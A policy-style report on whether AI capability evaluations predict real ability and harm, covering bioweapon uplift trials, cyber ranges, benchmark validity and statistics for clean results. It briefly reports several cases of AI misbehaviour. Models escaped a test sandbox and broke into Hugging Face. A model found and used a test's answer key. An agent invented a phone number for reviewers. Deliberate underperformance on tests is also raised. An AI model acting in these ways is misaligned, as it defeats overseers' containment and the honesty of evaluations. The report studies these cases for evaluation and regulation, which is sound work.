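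Even a finding as weak as "we can't rule it out" can justify safeguards. Under the invented costs used earlier, they were worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeded 3.2%. Hong's trial later included Opus 4 among its models. The trial's null result doesn't show that the safeguards were a false alarm, because it couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

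Success rates could plausibly jump suddenly from one model to the next. Suppose a project has three stages, and novices with AI succeed at them 90%, 90% and 5% of the time, so about 4% finish. If the next model avoids the mistake that was ruining the third stage, and success there rises to 90%, about 73% will finish. A trial of the older model would have given little warning unless its researchers had recorded where people got stuck. The wrong advice in Hong's DNA task looks like this kind of bottleneck, although correcting it would still have left other hard stages.

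Righetti thinks releasing a model before a trial finishes can be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that people can download.

The opposite complaint is that safeguards get in the way of legitimate research. Malicious users are so rare that most of the people stopped by even an accurate filter will be innocent, as with the polygraph in the ten-spies example. Righetti proposes building safeguards before they are urgently needed, so that developers have time to test them and reduce mistaken refusals. Another option is trusted access, where a developer gives vetted researchers different terms from the public.

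### Can a regulator compare companies?

The results of biological capability evaluations are not easy to compare across companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, as the EU's rules allow. Companies have mostly evaluated ordinary public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access, where vetted users may be able to do more with a model than the public can.

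Amazon's and OpenAI's evaluations also measure different things. Amazon compared plans that people wrote with and without AI. OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6.2, quoted at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), includes an exploratory test of whether the model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments. The model can't simply have memorised unpublished results, so this is a sensible test of scientific judgement. But it has no group of people working without AI, and a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether OpenAI's model helps novices more than Amazon's does.

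GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standard format and state in advance which response each capability threshold would trigger. A common format would at least show when two companies had measured different things.

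## What do cyber capability evaluations predict?

Cyber evaluations are easier to check against the real world than biological ones, because researchers can test a model's hacking skills on real software, with the owner's permission, without endangering anyone. So far, high scores have been a good sign of real technical ability. They have predicted harm less reliably, because harm also depends on what attackers want, how well companies defend themselves and how quickly they fix flaws. A regulator has to decide whether a test should predict ability or harm, because a test that predicts ability well can be nearly useless for predicting harm.

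### From puzzles to simulated companies

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines.

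A cyber range is a simulated network used to test the whole sequence of an attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
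| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

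A range's name can mislead too. AISI built Cooling Tower around the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the result didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished the range a month later. By then, according to The Decoder, the best models had saturated AISI's tests and were so far above earlier trends that forecasts had become unreliable.

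### The hardest range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

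Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's test result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Switching off safeguards is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, since some attackers may get around them. AISI could fix the setup error and repeat the runs. The absence of defenders is harder to allow for, because avoiding detection seems to be what the models are worst at. In short tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at attacking networks but only 52% at evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51% (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

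Irregular's results also show that short tests can miss a large difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the network attacks, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and any mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 94% of the time finishes 16% of attacks, compared with 74% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

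Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy. But Zero Energy is only one network, and a regulator would want to know how the models do on many.

### Does the ability carry over to real systems?

Some of the best evidence came from accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were taking a test called ExploitGym in an isolated environment. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for information about the test. According to Paubox (2026), the models reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face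 found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

Most of the models that reached real systems used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. So the incidents show that the models could get into some real systems, but not that they could defeat a careful defender. The incidents also reflect both the models' abilities and their inclinations, since an equally skilled model that stayed inside its test would have left no such evidence.

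GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A rule that restricted only models that solved Zero Energy would have left the model unrestricted even after the intrusion. Hard tests are useful for identifying exceptionally capable models, but not for showing that the models that fail them are harmless.

AISI has also deliberately tested models on a real system. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found several real faults, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

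Still, scores can exaggerate ability, especially on older tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's figures for ExploitBench, which show that the model scored 100% on the original test and 39% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. A regulator who relied on the old version would have overestimated how well the model handles flaws it hasn't seen.

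### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI, and that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Many cyber tests are meant to measure the ability to find flaws in real software, so the surge suggests that their scores reflect a real skill.

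Known exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of published flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 10% more newly exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%). Garrity concludes that AI's impact has been "real but modest". In a separate count, the security group Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year and known exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

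However, the number of exploited flaws can rise sharply even if the percentage stays steady. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If the same 1.4% rate applies to the 100,000 flaws published by mid-November, about 1,400 had been exploited by then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

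The figure of 14 in 1,061 is also a poor measure of what attackers do with AI. It covers only flaws that were disclosed, usually so that the software's makers could fix them, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. A count of exploited flaws also leaves out break-ins that don't need one, such as those that use a stolen password or a forgotten key.

### What have attackers done with AI?

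Developers' threat reports provide more direct evidence. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had got into a few.

Both campaigns took place before any model had finished The Last Ones, so a rule that restricted only models able to finish the range would not have restricted any of the models involved. People chose the targets and supplied tools, and a model that can't complete an attack alone can still do most of the work for someone who steps in when it gets stuck.

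The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen the same thing on a larger scale. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran hacking software made for security testing, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of it.

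So the harm depended heavily on things that no test of a single model measures, such as who had the hacking software and which companies had neglected their security. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI will probably make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals. A more capable model therefore adds little risk for a company that nobody wants to attack.

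### Is the harm just late?

One reply is that high scores do predict harm, but the harm takes time to arrive. Attackers have to get access to a model, build tools around it and choose victims. Half of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 had been published more than 80 days before they were added. If open-weight models trail the leaders in cyber ability by six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimated, abilities that AISI first saw in April would have reached anyone with a suitable computer around October or November.

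The timing of the official reports supports this reply. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. A regulator who had compared cyber test scores with harm at the end of the summer might have counted the high scores as false alarms and discarded a useful test.

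But more AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more total harm, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Without a date, the reply can also excuse any failed prediction. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives one, warning of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. By late 2028, it will be possible to check that forecast.

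### Should a trigger predict ability or harm?

OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is based on what a model can do. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. California's law instead defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage.

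Testers can still disagree when a rule is based on what a model is able to do. AISI thinks its results support a Critical rating for both Astra models, but Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Both could be right if they mean different things by "hardened". A binding rule would have to specify the target's defences, including whether anyone is monitoring the network.

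The choice of criterion can greatly change a test's apparent error rate. For the 1,061 flaws found with AI, nearly all of the reports were correct if the criterion is whether the flaw exists, but almost 99% were false alarms if it is whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw.

The same thing can happen with models. In the 200-model example, suppose "dangerous" means able to break into real companies. Ten models have that ability, and the test flags nine of them along with 19 others. Suppose attackers then do serious harm with six of the 200 models in the first year. Two of the six are among the nine capable models that the test flagged, and the other four are weaker models that the test passed and attackers combined with good hacking software.

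| | Criterion: ability | Criterion: harm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive models | 10 | 6 |
| Share of them that the test flags | 90% | 33% |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9 | 2.5 |

Both columns use the same test and results, so the decision about a flagged model should also be the same, provided the regulator counts the probability of harm only once. That means multiplying the 32% by the expected harm from an able model, or the 7% by the full harm of an attack.

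Ability is usually a better criterion than harm for a trigger. Evaluators can check it within weeks, before any harm occurs, and can still do so after a flagged model is restricted, when it is no longer possible to see what harm the model would have caused. Evidence of harm is still essential for deciding how strict the resulting duty should be. If capable models rarely led to damage, even without special safeguards, the loss ratio would fall and a lighter duty would be enough.

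A trigger based on ability would still miss the four weaker models. Evaluators could catch some of them by testing cheap models with the hacking software that criminals use, instead of alone. They also need to compare range scores with results against real companies whose security staff are on duty. AISI said in April that it would track how AI performs in penetration tests, in which a company lets someone attack its systems to find weak points.

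## What do general benchmarks predict?

General benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and office work. A model's score on one predicts its scores on others well. There is much less evidence about how well these scores predict performance in real work, and almost none about how well they predict harm. This lack of evidence matters in law because the European Commission can already consider benchmark results when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

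### How carefully do researchers build benchmarks?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and divided the remaining papers among 29 experts. For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its makers had defined the ability being tested, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their conclusions.

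Nearly every paper had a weakness. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, such as questions from an exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well on it may not do as well with harder numbers.

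About 53% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. That count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want. Only 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers precisely define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose tasks that represent the whole ability, and explain the limits of any material they reuse. They also recommend that makers check whether the questions appeared in models' training data, report uncertainty, study models' mistakes, and justify their claim about what the score means.

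The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many tests that companies and government institutes run. Its percentages therefore don't describe the cyber ranges or laboratory trials, which researchers designed with much more attention to realism.

### Two ways to test a benchmark against others

If a benchmark has no outcome to predict, researchers can still compare it with other benchmarks. One method is factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying abilities are needed to explain why models' scores rise and fall together. If a single ability g lies behind every test, then, with everything in standard deviations from the average,

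score on test i = λᵢ × g + variation peculiar to test i,

where λᵢ is how strongly test i reflects g. The correlation between tests i and j should then be λᵢ × λⱼ. Two coding tests that each have a λ of 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.64. If the correlation is really 0.85, they share something besides g, and the analyst adds a second factor.

The other method is predictive. The researcher hides some models' scores on one benchmark, predicts them from the remaining benchmarks, and measures the error.

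In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used both methods on a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu wanted to know whether the four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that the academic ones miss. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, so the main results depend on those.

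The factor analysis and the predictive test disagreed. In the factor analysis, the work benchmarks did not form their own factor, and by the standard rule the whole set had only one factor. In the predictive test, a set of three factors predicted the hidden work scores better than a single average of the other eleven benchmarks did. The three factors explained 81% of the variation and the average explained 77%, a reduction of about a sixth in the remaining error. That advantage appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with tree-based ones, which fitted the data less well.

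Both results can be right, because a predictive test can detect a much smaller gain than the factor rule can. The rule counts a second factor only if it is stronger than one random data would produce, and with 96 configurations, random data can produce quite a strong one.

A regulator could reasonably drop the work benchmarks and use one overall score to choose which models to examine, since that score captures most of the differences between models. A regulator who saw only the factor analysis might also use the score for a decision about one skill, but that would be riskier because the score could miss differences in that skill.

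A fixed cut-off on the overall score would also go out of date. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, so as models improve, nearly every new one would exceed the cut-off. Kearns found a similar problem with model size and built a statistical model that separates size from ability. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than existing methods did, but this test did not cover outcomes outside benchmarks.

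### When "unsafe" is always the right answer

Safety benchmarks are closer to what a regulator cares about, but three audits in 2026 found serious problems with them. In July, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

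F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a rule that labels every record "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The rule would get only 0.5 for balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly. A regulator could avoid being misled by F1 by asking for both shares.

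Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with two other safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so an incompetent model can get a good score. If its developer later made it more competent, that score could worsen even though the model was no more willing to do harm.

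A small sample also produced a misleading correlation. AgentHarm and R-Judge scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. An agency that validated a test on the few frontier models available could easily base a rule on a similar coincidence.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them, which leaves little to tell the models apart. Only the fourth, HarmBench, separated the 81 models well.

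HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart's team hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model that assumed each AI model has a single refusal ability gave the correct outcome a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for one that assumed a separate ability for each kind of request. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because an AI model that never memorised a text can't reproduce it, whether or not it would refuse. Two AI models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore differ considerably on the weapons questions that regulators care about most.

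### How much depends on the judge?

Most safety benchmarks use another AI model to judge the answers. In November, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied the scoring methods of five benchmarks to answers to all five benchmarks' questions. Each method scored the same answers, collected once from 13 open models, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring. The table shows the results for answers to the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

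| Scoring method | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

If a rule restricted models with more than 20% unsafe answers, this group's average would exceed the limit under four of the methods and fall within it under the fifth. The strictest method counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the most lenient checks for specific harmful details.

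Across the whole experiment, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the questions changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, because the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle moved nine places. Models near a legal threshold would probably be the hardest to classify consistently.

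Benchmarks also agreed more on some harms than on others. Their rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want evaluators to publish the full scoring method, including the judge model, its instructions and the cut-off, and to recheck the judge as models' answers change. A legal trigger would need to specify the whole scoring method, or a developer could lower its reported unsafe rate by choosing a different judge.

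Even a perfect judge would leave the link to harm open. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, while only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms. They suggest at least weighting a model's failures by how often people make each kind of request:

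estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind.

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. With data from real conversations, the formula gives about one unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and seven for hate. The gap is wider than in the test because requests involving hate are more common. These estimates measure exposure, so someone would still have to find out how many of those answers led to harm.

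### How long a task can a model do?

METR measures general ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which is easier to relate to work than a percentage score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. A curve of this kind has the form

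chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon describes how difficult tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when their work is graded as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

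The estimates are also rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. If a rule applied to models with a horizon above eight hours, nobody could be sure whether it covered this one. Choices in the analysis add uncertainty too. METR (2026) calculates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

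METR's time-horizon measure has nearly reached its upper limit for the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, the page still had no newer entries in early October. A policy trigger based on time horizons would therefore be least reliable for the models that regulators have the greatest need to assess.

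Replacing the tasks with harder ones changes the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models' time horizons on METR's old and new task sets. On the fitted line, a tenfold gap between two models on the old set becomes a gap of about sixteenfold on the new one. A law that set a threshold in hours would have to specify the version of the test, and the agency would need to recalculate the threshold whenever METR changed the tasks.

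### Does AI speed up real programmers?

METR has also measured how AI affects the speed of real work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected it to save time. Despite high coding scores, AI did not make these programmers faster.

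The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. Lenders have a similar gap in their data on applicants they reject, but here the programmers excluded themselves or their tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had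 expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger saving on those tasks fits METR's explanation, because they are the ones people were most likely to hold back.

METR is redesigning the study. One option is to give everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from choosing tasks that suit AI, though the work would be less like their usual job. Another is to run shorter, better-paid experiments so that fewer people drop out. An AI regulator planning its own trials should also expect more difficulty finding a comparison group once nearly everyone uses AI.

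### Where scores were wrong in both directions

Benchmarks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both that evaluators found by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did.

| Benchmark | Error in the score | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | Overstated usefulness | Project maintainers would not accept half of the fixes that passed |
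| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | Overstated ability | Agents found answers in online blogs |
| HCAST (software and research tasks) | Understated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% | A bug in the scoring |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research results) | Understated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% | Overly strict marking |

In a rule that restricts capable models, errors that inflate scores produce false positives and errors that lower scores produce false negatives. A regulator can't correct for these errors with a standard adjustment, because their size and direction depend on the test. Models that recognise a test and deliberately do badly would add more false negatives. Reading a sample of logs, especially for models near the threshold, would catch many of the ordinary errors.

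In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for also giving agents a few long, messy real-world tasks. People can step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and experts then study the logs. In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed help once, when it forgot where it had stored some login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. Writing the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

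A success like this is direct evidence that a model can do a whole job, including the parts that benchmarks leave out, and it can give a regulator warning before the ability becomes widespread. It is poor evidence of how often the model would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. A failure is even weaker evidence, since a bigger budget or a second try might have changed the result. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations are hard to repeat and can't cleanly rank models. The evaluations would therefore suit a decision to investigate one model better than a cut-off for all models.

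### From other benchmarks to the outside world

Zhu's 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between an overall score and a hidden benchmark. If the hidden benchmark has a correlation of only 0.5 with some real outcome, and the overall score is related to that outcome only through the benchmark, then the correlation between the overall score and the outcome is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. Researchers have measured how strongly overall scores correlate with many benchmarks, but how strongly those benchmarks correlate with real outcomes is mostly guesswork.

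Of the 71 quantitative findings about AI progress in the sample for Costa's audit, 62 were benchmark results and four were field experiments. METR's task-length programme supplied 52 of the 71, so errors in METR's methods could affect most of the findings.

The productivity trials also can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores lead to bigger changes in the outcome, which a regulator would need to know, because they compare people working with and without AI. Researchers would have to give people the same real work and several models with different scores. METR (2026) said in February that it was studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact. Even if scores strongly predicted changes in productivity, that would be weak evidence that they predict harm.

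For now, general benchmarks are best used as compute thresholds already are, to choose models for closer examination. Unlike compute thresholds, they can identify a small model that is unusually capable for its size. A high score could reasonably trigger biological and cyber testing, where a false alarm does little harm. Models that developers have trained for one of those fields shouldn't be exempt because of a low score.

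## Can a clean result show that a model is safe?

A test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but a clean result doesn't show that the ability is absent. The evaluators may have run too few trials or used poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. A clean result can still be strong evidence of safety if the test is known to catch dangerous models reliably.

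One success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can take over the simulated network. But if the model fails all ten times, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker could keep trying.

Even a success needs checking, because models can cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results the institute publishes, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the scores.

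### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

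p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if none of 300 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 1%.

Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research lab, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully has a harm rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. That isn't very reassuring if the harm is serious. If the rate were 0.57%, someone who tried 200 different prompts would have a 68% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

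### How many clean prompts are enough?

In the earlier example with a loss ratio of 100 and even odds of danger, a clean result had to be 100 times more probable from a safe model than from a dangerous one. Kaur calculates how many prompts that takes. The table also shows how often a model with each harm rate would complete AdvBench without giving a harmful answer.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed when L = 100 |
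|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 92,097 |

If the worry is a 1% harm rate, 520 prompts with no harmful response lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%, so Kaur doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless. If the worry is a 0.1% rate, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

The last column assumes that the safe model does half as much harm as the dangerous one, because developers often claim that kind of improvement. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would answer 915 prompts without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time, so a regulator that required a clean result would fail nearly every model it considered safe. If a safe model is instead one that never gives a harmful answer, 459 clean prompts are enough when the dangerous model's harm rate is 1%.

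The calculation also assumes independent trials. Benchmark makers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual rough correction is

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

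A bigger benchmark can't fix a poor choice of prompts, because its results apply only to prompts like those it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

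### Testing for absence

Evaluators who report that a model lacks an ability often haven't run enough trials to support the claim. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a test that puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. The test assumes that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed results very improbable. When they applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

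Evaluators need more trials to rule out several abilities at once, because each test is another chance to be wrong. They need 299 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that one ability appears in fewer than 1% of trials. To show this for all ten of a set of abilities with the same overall confidence, the simplest correction is to split the 5% chance of error equally among them. That leaves 0.5% for each ability, which raises the requirement to 528 clean trials per ability.

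They can save some of that effort by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability.

Evaluators can also allow a few failures in a longer test. A model with a 0.1% harm rate, a tenth of a 1% limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. If the rule allowed one failure in 473 trials, the same model would pass 92% of the time, and a model at the 1% limit would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

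### Sharper tests need fewer trials

A skilled team that attacks a model for a week, changing its approach as it learns, can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose the team gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing harmful, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11, the same as for a pass on the imaginary test. Three independent failures to get a harmful result give a ratio of 1/729, which easily meets the standard that took 915 clean prompts to meet.

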